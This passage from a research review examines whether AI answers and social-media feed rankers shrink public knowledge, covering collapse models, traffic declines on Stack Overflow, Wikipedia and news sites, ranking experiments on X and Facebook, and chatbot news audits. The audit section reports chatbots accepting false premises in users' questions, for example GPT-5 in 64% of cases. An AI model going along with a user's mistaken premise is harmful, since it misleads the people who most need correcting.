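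The model also assumes that people give no weight to what their effort does for others. This fits a software engineer who fixes a bug and moves on better than it fits scientists and reporters, whose job is to publish what they find. Acemoglu and colleagues explore a related case in which public evidence grows with effort raised to a power β. When β is small, public evidence hardly depends on how hard people work on their own cases. Collapse is then a trap only if the elasticity exceeds 4/β, which is 8 when β is one half. Institutions also matter. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a plain-language summary of the model, gives professions with mandatory training as a case where AI erodes collective knowledge without eliminating it.

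Even an elasticity of 4 assumes a strong response, since it means that people who lose a tenth of the reward for their effort cut that effort by about a third. In their critical appraisal of the model, *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) point out that nobody has measured this elasticity, although the main result depends on it. They also object that people may redirect the effort AI saves them towards harder problems, and so produce a different kind of public knowledge. The mechanism would fail if most people did that.

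The assumption that AI adds no general knowledge is the one that progress in AI is most likely to overturn. In an extension, Acemoglu and colleagues let AI systems produce evidence of their own, which they call synthetic data. If M is the amount produced in each period, the recursion becomes

1/X(t + 1) = S + 1/(X(t) + E + M).

With S = 0.1, if human evidence falls from 2 to 1 and machines supply the missing 1, the society's stock stays at 3.58. If people stop gathering evidence altogether and machines still supply 1, the stock settles at 2.70, so it cannot collapse completely. More accurate advice still lowers the stock in this version, but only because the machines' contribution, M, stays fixed while the advice improves. In reality, the same progress in AI may raise both M and the accuracy of the advice, and the outcome then depends on whether machines add evidence faster than people reduce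 theirs.

### AI systems that find things out

AI already produces new knowledge in some fields, and Acemoglu and colleagues give examples. AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go in 2017 by playing against itself. In 2022 another system discovered faster ways to multiply matrices, a basic operation in computing. Later systems prove theorems with a proof assistant, a program that checks every step. Algorithms and proofs count as general knowledge in the model because anyone can build on them.

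In all these fields a machine can check its own output against an objective standard, such as the rules of Go or logic. When nobody can check the output, training on it can make a system worse.

Mathematics is also the field where collapse was already least likely, since theorems don't go out of date. With S = 0 the recursion becomes X(t + 1) = X(t) + E, and the stock can't fall however little anyone adds. Medicine and current affairs change constantly, and reasoning can't replace a trial or a visit to the scene. In the laboratory sciences AI does part of the work, such as helping scientists design new proteins, but someone still has to make a protein and test it to find out whether the design works.

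A hypothesis adds nothing to E until someone tests it. If AI helps scientists produce hypotheses faster than they can test them, the backlog grows while the supply of tested results stays much the same. A longer backlog therefore doesn't mean scientists are running fewer tests.

### Programmers stop asking in public

People most often cite Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions in public, as evidence of knowledge collapse. In *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?*, Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2023) studied what happened after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 by comparing the site with four others that ChatGPT was less able to replace. Two were programming sites for Russian and Chinese users, who had no official access to ChatGPT, and two were mathematics sites, where it still performed poorly. Relative to these,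 weekly posts on Stack Overflow fell by 16% on average over the first six months, and by about 25% towards the end of that period. New posts received about as many votes for and against as earlier ones had, which suggests that the decline was not limited to low-quality posts.

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, object that comparing Stack Overflow with other websites cannot separate ChatGPT's effect from anything else that affected only Stack Overflow. For a stricter test, they compared 26 Reddit communities where people ask for practical advice, such as legal or medical help, with 90 Reddit hobby communities over the same months. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, posts in the advice communities rose by an estimated 5.1% relative to the hobby ones, and the data rule out a fall of more than 3.4%.

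AI-written posts could have hidden a loss of human ones, so the researchers also ran 274,411 posts through an AI-text detector. The share of AI-written posts rose 2 to 3 percentage points more in the advice communities, less than the 5.1 points needed to hide even the smallest decline that earlier research had reported for Reddit.

They then repeated the comparison at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed and often found apparent effects as large as the published ones. One group of Reddit communities, where people ask questions out of curiosity, lost 18% of its posts after the launch, but it had already been shrinking at about that rate. Anyone who compared only the number of posts before and after the launch would have attributed the whole decline to ChatGPT.

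This criticism makes the early estimate for Stack Overflow less certain, but the gradual decline that began before ChatGPT can't explain the later drop. Before ChatGPT, weekly posts were falling by about 7,000 a year, to around 60,000 in late 2022. At that rate, the site would still have had more than 30,000 posts a week in mid-2026. It received only 1,442 questions in all of July 2026, down from a monthly peak of 207,204 in March 2014, according to the trade news site PPC Land, which used data from Stack Overflow's own database.

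The questions people still post are harder. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used an AI classifier to grade 54,600 questions about the programming language Python by difficulty. Over the three years after ChatGPT's release, basic questions fell from 33% to 7%, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. Basic and intermediate questions declined mainly on topics the site already covered heavily, where a language model has the most text to learn from.

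Those figures are shares of a rapidly shrinking total, so they don't show that AI has taken over only the routine questions. If a third of the 60,000 weekly posts in late 2022 were questions, and 15% of those were advanced, programmers were asking about 3,000 advanced questions a week. That is twice the number of questions of every kind in all of July 2026. Novel questions did increase at first. Neha Sharma and a colleague named Li found that questions combining topics in new ways rose by 3.9% after ChatGPT's release, or about 1,672 a month, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine. But their data end in 2023, and the site's total for July 2026 is smaller than that monthly increase.

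None of these counts shows that programmers discover less. Someone who fixes a bug with a chatbot's help still runs the code and sees whether it works, but programmers have largely stopped doing this where others can read it. Kallel and El Louadi note that one can't tell from a count of public posts whether knowledge has disappeared or moved into private chats and company documents. The difference matters less for social learning, because evidence that nobody else can see doesn't add to the public stock. But an AI company can learn from its users' private conversations, so some of that knowledge may return to the public as chatbot answers.

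### Fewer visits to Wikipedia

Wikipedia's readers and writers are mostly different people, so a loss of readers does not necessarily mean a loss of knowledge. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) gives the best estimate of the lost reading. Google introduced AI Overviews, the written summaries above search results, in the United States in May 2024 but in the European Union only in 2025, so the paper compares search-engine visits to about 500,000 English articles with visits to their German versions.

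The average English article received 4,222 such visits a month before the change and 3,559 a month in the eight months after it, or 84.3% as many. The average German article went from 624 to 557, or 89.2% as many. English therefore lost about 5.5% relative to German (84.3 / 89.2 = 94.5%). A similar comparison with French gives 4.8%. The percentage decline in German was over two thirds as large as the decline in English, even though German had no AI Overviews by default. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so the effect on American readers was probably larger than 5.5%. Some work, such as *When Search Eats the Web* (2026), still cites a figure of 15% from an earlier version of the research.

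Total readership has fallen further. According to Pew Research Center, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in October 2025 that human page views had fallen about 8% in a year, and attributed the decline to AI. The Signpost (2026), a newspaper by and for Wikipedia's editors, cites a 23% fall in visits between 2022 and 2025. It argues that AI summaries are probably not the main cause and that the reason may be a generational change.

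The foundation warns that fewer visits may lead to fewer volunteers, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*. So far there is little sign of this. In *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025) had a ChatGPT model write its own versions of recent, popular Wikipedia articles. They compared the articles it imitated well with those it didn't, up to November 2023. Among articles up to six months old, those it imitated well lost about 29,000 views and about seven edits a month relative to the others, though chance could explain the difference in edits. The gap in views arose mostly because the other articles gained readers. *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (2024) found no significant change in the number of editors in most languages. The number did change in five languages,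 but ChatGPT wasn't available in three of them.

These data come from the early days of chatbots, and editors may take years to respond to a shrinking audience. But the MIT Stone Center goes beyond what the data support when it cites declining activity on Wikipedia as evidence that AI has hindered the building of collective knowledge.

### Publishers who live on visits

News organisations have more to lose from a fall in traffic, because visits bring in the advertising and subscriptions that pay reporters. In a randomised experiment reported in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026), clicks on ordinary search results fell by 39.8% when an AI summary appeared, and users were no happier with their searches, according to PPC Land. The 1,065 participants were volunteers using Chrome on desktop computers, so the figure may not hold for everyone.

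Industry data are consistent with this, though the cause is less certain. *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers* (Southern, 2026) reports that publishers' traffic from Google Search fell by 40% in a year, while direct visits grew. *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) reports that total American visits to top news sites fell by 30%, from about 68 million in November 2024 to 47.6 million in August 2026. However, interest in news was unusually high in November 2024 because of the presidential election.

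A reader who learns the result of a council vote from an accurate summary is as well informed as one who opens the article, so a lost click doesn't by itself mean that the public knows less. The public loses evidence when the newspaper can no longer afford to send a reporter to the council. Flynn and Fischer report layoffs and mergers among publishers, which are much more direct evidence of that loss than any count of visits. But we can't tell from the number of layoffs how much original reporting has stopped.

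Publishers can also keep their evidence away from AI systems. About a quarter of the thousand most popular websites restrict AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, compared with a tenth of the top million, according to *When Search Eats the Web*. If the best-funded sources are the most likely to block crawlers, chatbots will answer from worse material even while good reporting continues. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) found that publishers that blocked the crawlers lost about 7% of their total traffic within six weeks.

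### What to measure

Much of the evidence concerns traffic because traffic is easy to count. An assessor needs other measures to tell whether a population is still gathering evidence.

1. **New observations.** Count completed trials, field measurements, documented bugs or council meetings with a reporter present, and compare the total with how fast the subject changes. If E = 1, the stock settles at 9.5 when S is 0.01 and at 0.62 when S is 1. A fall in reporting that hardly matters for medieval history could be serious for local politics.
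2. **The share that becomes public.** Ask a sample of programmers or doctors what they found out last month and where they recorded it. This would help separate knowledge that has moved from knowledge that nobody produced.
3. **The elasticity of effort.** Give randomly chosen professionals AI advice of differing accuracy, and record how much they still investigate for themselves and how much they publish. The collapse model depends on this number more than on any other, and it probably differs between fields.
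4. **Tests, including those of AI results.** Count hypotheses that someone has tested, and note what did the checking. A machine-checked proof counts in full, while a protein design counts once a laboratory has tried it.
5. **The same measures where AI changed little.** Compare similar communities over the same months, then repeat the comparison at dates before the AI system existed. If it finds an "effect" at those dates too, the method is picking up an older trend.

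## What evidence does the feed let through?

After someone posts evidence on a social platform, the feed ranker determines who sees it. There are far more posts than anyone could read, and the ranker ranks them mostly by predicting what each user will do with each one.

### From a representative stream to a selected one

A typical ranker first narrows the available posts to a shortlist, taking some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. It then estimates how likely the user is to like, share or reply to each post, multiplies each probability by the value the platform puts on that action, and adds up the results. The posts with the highest totals go to the top.

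Suppose a platform ranks posts by expected points, with 1 point for a like and 10 for a reply. A sober report of a drug trial has a 4% chance of a like and a 0.2% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.06. An angry post claiming that the company rigged the trial has a 3% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.03 + 0.20 = 0.23. The angry post ranks higher even though fewer people like it, and the score doesn't take accuracy into account.

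People click more on what they see first. In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026), 432 people saw lists of ten news articles in random order. Each step up the list made an article about 9% more likely to be clicked, so the top article was about 2.2 times as likely to be clicked as the bottom one.

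These preferences change what a reader can learn. Suppose a treatment works, and 60% of the posts about it support this while 40% support the false view that it doesn't. The posts supporting the false view are more surprising, so the ranker shows each of them three times as often. They are then shown 40 × 3 = 120 times for every 60 times the other posts are shown, so only one third of what people see supports the truth.

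In general, if a share p of posts support the truth and the ranker shows each of the others r times as often, the share that readers see is

p / (p + r(1 − p)).

With p at 60%, the false view gets the majority as soon as r passes 1.5.

Reading more posts from the selected stream makes a reader less likely to be right. A reader who sides with the majority is right 26% of the time after three posts and less than 0.1% of the time after 101. If posts reached readers in their true proportions, reading more would help, just as adding voters does in Condorcet's theorem. Every post could be an honest account by a real patient, so fact-checking each one would find nothing wrong. A reader who knew the factor of three could correct for it, but few readers could know it.

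A ranker can also favour accurate posts, if they happen to be more engaging. Theorists have tried to work out when ranking favours accurate posts and when it doesn't.

### Doubtful claims and like-minded readers

In *A Model of Online Misinformation*, Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Siderius (2024) study what network a platform would build if it cared only about engagement. An article with a left-wing or right-wing message passes from user to user. Users know how reliable its source is, but not whether the article itself is accurate. Each user can share it, ignore it or publicly dislike it. Users enjoy having others pass on what they shared and suffer when others call it false, so they share what they think is probably accurate.

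Suppose a source is accurate half the time, and that accurate articles support the correct side 90% of the time and misleading ones 10% of the time. If the source publishes a right-wing article, Bayes' rule implies that a reader who was 80% sure the right-wing side is correct will give the article a 74% chance of being accurate. A reader who was 20% sure will give it 26%. If people share anything they consider at least 60% likely to be accurate, only readers like the first will share the article. If the source is accurate 90% of the time, the two readers put the chance at 96% and 76%, and both share it.

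The platform gets the most engagement from a reliable article by showing it to everyone, and from a doubtful one by showing it only to people who already agree with it. Acemoglu and his co-authors prove that engagement with doubtful articles is highest in a network with as much homophily as possible, meaning one that links people mainly to others like themselves. In such a network, false claims are least likely to reach the people who could best spot them. The platform is more likely to choose this network when society is more polarized or articles are more divisive.

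Everyone in the model is fully rational, and the platform is indifferent to accuracy but knows how reliable each article is. Real platforms don't design a network for each article, but a ranker that learns from clicks and complaints could end up doing something similar without anyone intending it.

### When popularity decides what people see

Dasaratha and He (2022), in *Learning from Viral Information*, study many stories circulating at once. Each new user finds and posts a story that has, say, a 55% chance of being true. The platform then shows the user a feed of, say, seven earlier stories, and the user endorses three. The virality weight is the chance that the platform picks each story in the feed in proportion to its past endorsements instead of at random. Users know how the platform picks stories, and they want to endorse true ones.

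If everyone endorses the side that most of their feed supports, the formula in the paper gives these long-run results.

| Virality weight | Correct stories in the feed, good outcome | Correct stories in the feed, bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | Does not occur |
| 0.3 | 57% | Does not occur |
| 0.6 | 69% | Does not occur |
| 0.76 | 78% | 36% |
| 1 | 88% | 15% |

Popularity helps at first because an endorsement carries information about the other stories that the endorser saw. But at a threshold of about 0.76, a second outcome becomes possible, in which most of what people see is wrong. Early luck decides which outcome a society gets. Average accuracy drops at the threshold, just after the feed was working best.

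In the bad outcome, 55% of new stories are still right, and people still post them. But the feed mostly shows older wrong stories, so people come to believe and endorse those, which keeps them popular. Unlike in a cascade, where people stop using their own evidence, people here keep publishing it, but hardly anyone sees it.

Rational users know that this can happen, but they can't tell which outcome they are in. Above the threshold they rely more on their own evidence, which helps a little. Dasaratha and He simulated feeds of six, eight and ten stories with users who adapt in this way. At every virality weight tested above the threshold, society ended in the bad outcome more than 22% of the time. In that outcome, people gave the truth less than a 38% chance on average after reading their feeds.

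A platform can make the bad outcome very unlikely in a large population by picking stories at random while a topic is new and switching to popularity later. This lets independent evidence accumulate first, and the platform doesn't need to judge which stories are true. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) found another threshold in simulations of a different recommender. No single post could come to dominate while popularity counted for less than half of the selection, unless the ranker had a very short memory.

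### Rankings that reward likes and shares

In the second stage of the clicking experiment by D'Ignazi and colleagues, 1,534 Americans saw lists that changed as people used them. Each list held ten articles about one event, from outlets across the political spectrum. Participants clicked on one article and then reported whether they would like or share it.

Under a neutral rule, each click added one point to an article's score, and everyone saw the same list. Under an engagement rule, a click followed by a like or share added 101 points, and left-wing, centrist and right-wing participants had separate lists. In the first stage, people with strong views had liked or shared about half of the articles they opened, compared with 30–40% for everyone else. A click from someone with strong views therefore added about 51 points on average, while a click from someone who likes or shares 35% of the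 time added about 36.

Under the engagement rule, left-wing and right-wing participants clicked about 20% more often on the most extreme articles from their own side and 15–20% less often on centrist articles. Centrist participants' clicks hardly changed. Because the rule combined personal lists with a reward for likes and shares, the experiment can't separate their effects, though simulations suggest that personal lists do more to polarize the two sides. The experiment measured clicks, not beliefs, and centrist articles aren't necessarily more accurate.

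Writers and video makers respond to rankings too. *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues, 2026) models a recommender that offers each user the content closest to their current opinion. In the model, creators drift towards the audience the recommender gives them and end up in separate clusters. Even a random sample of posts would then be unrepresentative, because the recommender has changed what people produce.

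Pushing the right answer at everyone might not work either. Grünter, Johansson and Fontan (2026), in *On personal recommendations in social networks*, model people who discount recommendations that are far from their own view. Opinions run from −1 to 1, and the platform wants everyone at 1. In each round, people average their neighbours' opinions with the term

u × exp(−α(u − x)²),

where u is the recommended opinion, x is the person's own, and α measures how quickly they lose interest as the two diverge. With α at 4, a population that starts at 0 and keeps receiving the recommendation 0.7 ends up at 0.7. If the platform recommends 0.9 instead, the same population settles at about 0.05. Part of this result comes from the formula, in which a recommendation that people reject pulls them towards 0 instead of leaving them where they were.

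### The X experiment

The best evidence on a real feed comes from *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, which showed only posts from accounts they followed, newest first. Without X's help, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks.

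About three quarters of the participants had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand, so the study is effectively two experiments. It measures the effect of switching the algorithm on among the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, and the effect of switching it off among the other 3,759. The samples are smaller for some outcomes, especially which accounts people followed.

| Outcome | Switching on | Switching off |
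|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues important to Republicans | +4.7 points | +0.9 points |
| Considers the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Has a negative view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Chance could easily explain every figure in the last column. If switching off had undone the effect of switching on, those figures would have been about as large as the ones beside them, but negative. The group that switched off was three times as large as the group that switched on, so the difference isn't due to too little data. Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how they felt about the other side.

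Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people followed. The algorithm showed users posts from conservative activists they didn't yet follow, and some users began to follow them. Turning the algorithm off didn't undo those follows, so the activists' posts appeared in the chronological feed too. Among people who had switched the algorithm on, the chronological feed contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than it did among those who never switched.

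This explanation is plausible but not certain, because people had chosen their original feed themselves and the two groups may differ in ways the researchers couldn't measure, such as personality. Adjusting for age, education and similar characteristics did not change the result.

A browser extension also recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed. News organisations supplied 26.7% of the posts in the chronological feed and 11.3% in the algorithmic one. The ratio of news to other posts was about a third as high in the algorithmic feed, a bias as strong as the factor of three in the earlier example. The algorithmic feed's political bias was much weaker, favouring conservative posts over liberal ones by a factor of about 1.14. Political activists' posts and entertainment replaced much of the news.

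For social learning, the missing news may matter more than the shift to the right, because reporters are among the few people on a platform whose job is to find out what happened. But the study didn't measure whether posts were accurate, and an activist's post can be more accurate than a newspaper's. Most of the attitudes in the table also have no correct answer, so a change such as coming to care more about inflation than about health care isn't a move towards the truth or away from it.

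### The Meta experiments and the dispute over them

Earlier experiments had suggested that feed rankers hardly affect political views. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds during the 2020 American election. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. According to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*, an interview with Guess, two related experiments also left attitudes unchanged. One reduced posts from like-minded sources, and the other removed reshared posts.

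The chronological feeds contained more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, so Meta's ranking algorithms had evidently been filtering some of it out. A chronological feed isn't a representative sample of the evidence either, since it favours whoever posts most often.

These results may mean that feed rankers have little influence on what people think about politics, or, as Gauthier and colleagues suggest, they may reflect the experiment's design. Nearly everyone in the Meta experiment had already used the algorithm for years, so the experiment tested only the effect of switching it off. Switching off X's algorithm changed nothing either, and a researcher who had run only that half of the X experiment would have concluded that the algorithm had no effect.

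The platforms may also differ. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), considers the two sets of results complementary. He thinks X's ranker amplified the most engaging content, which happened to be conservative in America in 2023. Elsewhere it could push people in another direction.

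The X results make the Meta findings much weaker evidence that rankers are harmless, but don't establish that Facebook's ranker ever shifted anyone's views. An experiment that switched the algorithm on for people new to Facebook would help settle whether it did.

### Changing the order of hostile posts

Comparing whole feeds mixes many changes together. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only one thing in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, published in *Science* in 2025. During the 2024 American election campaign, 1,256 X users installed a browser extension that sent their feed to a language model. The model looked for eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic content, such as contempt for the other party's supporters or support for political violence, and flagged any political post that contained at least four. Flagged posts made up about a tenth of what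 participants normally saw.

After three days with no changes, the extension moved these posts down for some participants and added more of them for others. Northeastern University notes that nothing was removed from the feed, and users who scrolled far enough still found the demoted posts. A week later, participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers estimated that each change equalled roughly three years of the long-term trend in American hostility between parties.

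Piccardi and colleagues suspect that engagement ranking already amplifies hostile posts, because political posts get more engagement than other posts. Their data only partly support this, since hostile political posts got no more engagement than other political posts.

The experiment shows that the order of posts can affect people within a week, and that outside researchers can test this without the platform's cooperation. We cannot tell from these findings whether participants ended up knowing more.

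### The few measurements of knowledge

One of the Meta experiments did measure what people knew. For three months around the 2020 election, a random group of Facebook users saw no reshared posts. They saw much less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources, and ended up knowing less about the news. This result may not hold for all Facebook users, because those who agreed to take part may not be typical.

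Critics often propose restricting reshared posts, the viral part of a feed. In this experiment, removing them seems to have affected people's knowledge more through the news they lost than through the unreliable material they avoided. Attitudes did not change, so measuring them alone would have missed the effect on knowledge.

Survey evidence also supports the value of news but is less favourable to social media. Van Aelst et al. (2026), in *News Use, Political Knowledge, and Misperceptions*, surveyed people in 18 Western countries. People who followed traditional news, especially public broadcasters, tended to know more about politics, while those who got news from social media and messaging apps tended to know less and hold more false beliefs. These are correlations, and people with little interest in politics may both know less and rely on whatever news appears in their feeds.

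A social media company partly decides how much news its feed shows. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) describes how Facebook repeatedly changed its algorithm to show less news and less content about elections and social issues. If news exposure generally improves knowledge, users probably learned less about public affairs as a result, but this is hard to confirm because nobody randomised the changes.

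### What trials on individuals miss

Nearly all of these experiments changed the feeds of a few thousand people and left everyone else's alone. The participants' friends kept sharing the same posts, and the same posts stayed popular. Experiments like this can't detect effects that appear only when a whole network changes.

In Dasaratha and He's example, these effects can be much larger than any that researchers would find in a trial. Suppose a society is stuck in the bad outcome at a virality weight of 0.76, where 36% of the stories in the feed are correct. Researchers lower the weight to 0.70 for a few thousand users out of millions. Because the popular stories are still the wrong ones, the share of correct stories in those users' feeds rises only to about 37.5%, and the researchers will probably find no effect on beliefs. If the platform made the same change for everyone, the bad outcome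 could no longer persist, and the share of correct stories would eventually rise to about 75%.

The opposite error is also possible. A feature such as a list of the most popular posts can help the first thousand people who use it but might do harm once everyone's endorsements depend on it.

### What an audit should record

To find out how a ranker selects, an auditor needs to know which posts it passed over as well as which it showed. The X researchers did part of this by recording two feeds for the same person at the same moment. A platform could do better by logging every candidate post for a random sample of feeds, along with each post's score and position and whether the user saw it.

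For each post, the auditor should then record which answer it supports, what kind of source it comes from, and whether it reports an observation or repeats someone else's. This is easiest for questions that have since been settled, such as whether a drug passed its trial. Comparing the shown posts with the candidates gives the factor r from the worked example. An r of 1 means the ranker passes on the evidence in the proportions it received. Checking for this is a better test for learning than checking whether the feed balances left and right.

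Three more records would help explain that number. The auditor should record the topic's age, because early selection can decide which answer becomes popular. The auditor should also note how the user came to follow each account, since a year-old recommendation can still shape a chronological feed. And the log should include any correction or crowd-written note visible when the user saw the post.

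The accuracy of popular posts needs to be measured separately. In Dasaratha and He's model, when a society is stuck in the bad outcome, the most popular posts are disproportionately wrong, even though most posts are right. A sample of ordinary posts could therefore look accurate while the posts that reach millions are misleading.

Finally, someone has to ask users factual questions with known answers before and after any change to the ranking. Ideally the platform would make the change for whole communities with few links between them, such as separate towns or language groups, and choose at random which go first. That would measure how the ranker affects what people in a network know, including effects they pass on to each other.

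## Do chatbot answers move people towards the truth?

A chatbot writes its own answer instead of passing on what other people wrote, as a feed ranker does, so the answer can be wrong even when all its sources are right. To find out whether chatbots help a population learn, researchers need to measure how accurate the answers are, whether people know more after reading them, and whether people can tell a good answer from a bad one. A chatbot can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

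### Accuracy on the day's news

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots on same-day news for two weeks in February 2026. Each day the researchers collected articles from six BBC services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. A language model turned the articles into 150 multiple-choice questions about details such as a figure, a place or a quotation. The chatbots could search the web, and an answer counted as right if it matched the BBC article. In a separate test, the researchers gave four of the chatbots English questions that contained a factual mistake.

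| Chatbot | Right on ordinary questions | Right on questions with a mistake | Noticed the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 19% | 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | Not tested | Not tested |

Newer models have replaced those tested, so the kinds of error the tests found are more useful to know than the scores. The scores for ordinary questions also overstate how accurate the chatbots would be in normal use, because users don't usually supply five possible answers. When the researchers removed the options from one day's questions in April, average accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 71%.

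Some of the errors, however, were disagreements between sources. BBC Hindi reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, so chatbots that found English reports giving 10–12% were marked wrong. In about a third of all errors, as in this example, the chatbot faithfully reported a source on the same topic that gave different details. In another 39% it failed to find enough relevant material, and in 9% it had the right information but put its answer in a form the scoring program couldn't read. Only 3% of errors came from misreading the right source.

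The chatbots' main weakness was therefore in finding evidence, especially in Hindi. All six chatbots did worst in that language, with an average accuracy of 79%, compared with 89–91% in the others. When answering Hindi questions, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. The gap was partly because BBC Hindi covers more local news, which chatbots find harder in every language. The researchers also sent all their questions from American servers, which may have favoured English sources. But a chatbot that relies on English sources will miss a village event that only a Hindi-language reporter covered.

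Earlier audits found more problems, though they measured something broader. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, had journalists in 18 countries assess four AI assistants. The part that repeated an earlier BBC audit found significant problems in 37% of answers, down from 51%. Not all of these problems were factual errors. According to DW, a German broadcaster that took part in the EBU audit, the BBC audit found that almost a fifth of the answers that cited BBC content introduced factual errors.

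Neither audit covered the AI summaries above search results, which far more people see. Each question in the 2026 audit had one correct answer, so we can learn little from it about how chatbots handle contested claims.

### Questions that contain a mistake

People often misremember the news they ask about. One of the BBC articles reported an estimate by the Center for Progressive Reform that the White House had started or completed 53% of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government. Suzgun and colleagues asked for the same figure but attributed the estimate to the Heritage Foundation. They offered "insufficient information" as a sixth option and counted "53%" as wrong.

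Some errors on this test are therefore mild, since a user who reads "53%" gets the right figure but the wrong source. Still, GPT-5 accepted the false premise in 64% of cases. People who believe something false are the most likely to build it into a question, so a chatbot with this weakness is least reliable for the people who most need correcting, even if it isn't sycophantic about their opinions.

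Pointing out the mistake is useful even if the answer that follows is wrong, because it warns the user. Claude pointed out the mistake more often than Grok, although Grok chose the right option more often. An audit that recorded only the final answers would not have shown Claude's advantage.

### Right once and right every time

The effect of a chatbot's errors on a population also depends on whether everyone gets the same errors. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, grouped into families of four. The five best models were right 96–98% of the time on a single try, but they averaged 85.8% when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

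Much of this drop comes from requiring four correct answers instead of one. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors fall at random, it will get four questions in a row right 0.97⁴ = 88.5% of the time. If it always failed on the same families of questions, its consistency score would stay near 97%. The best models' errors therefore seem to be mostly scattered across families.

A population can correct independent errors much more easily than shared ones, as with the votes in Condorcet's theorem. If three people ask a chatbot and each has an independent 97% chance of getting the right answer, the majority will be right 99.7% of the time.

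Errors about the news may not be equally scattered. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam* involved interpreting images. Suzgun and colleagues found that chatbots from all four companies gave similar wrong answers to the Hindi news questions, probably because their search systems had the same weaknesses.

### What people know afterwards

In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked 1,147 British residents how much they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19 policy. Each participant then researched two of the four topics, using either a search engine or one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral), and rated all the statements again.

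After researching a topic, people believed true statements about it more and false ones less. In the units of the statistical analysis, research improved their ability to tell true from false by 0.26, and the estimated improvement was 0.02 larger with a chatbot than with a search engine. The 95% range for that difference runs from −0.09 to 0.13, so chatbots could have been anywhere from about a third less effective than search to about 50% more effective. The title's "as effectively" is the best estimate but not a firm finding, because the range extends in both directions beyond the differences that the researchers had defined in advance as negligible.

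Chatbot users finished in 18 minutes on average instead of 20. People could use the saved time to look up something else, though the trial didn't test whether they would.

*AI chatbots and political learning*, by Taylor and Richey, reports two nationally representative American experiments, on crime rates and vaccine safety, that included a group with no help. People who used ChatGPT learned more than that group and about as much as people who used Google, although people who engaged directly with ChatGPT understood the material somewhat better.

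These are average effects of having access to a chatbot, and conversations differ because people steer them. *Learning Through Dialogue* (Furniturewala, Yeo and Jaidka, 2026) analysed 397 political conversations with a chatbot instructed to guide people through the evidence without giving them the answers. Fuller explanations were associated with larger knowledge gains only when users were also reasoning actively about the material. But the researchers didn't assign people to reason more or less, and people who reason actively may learn more from any source. More generally, *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) explains that random assignment can show the effect of giving someone a chatbot, but can't on its own show which part of the conversation caused that effect.

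### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Chatbots can also correct firmly held beliefs. In a study published in *Science* in 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked roughly 2,200 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons in a short conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker judged 127 of 128 sampled claims by the model to be true.

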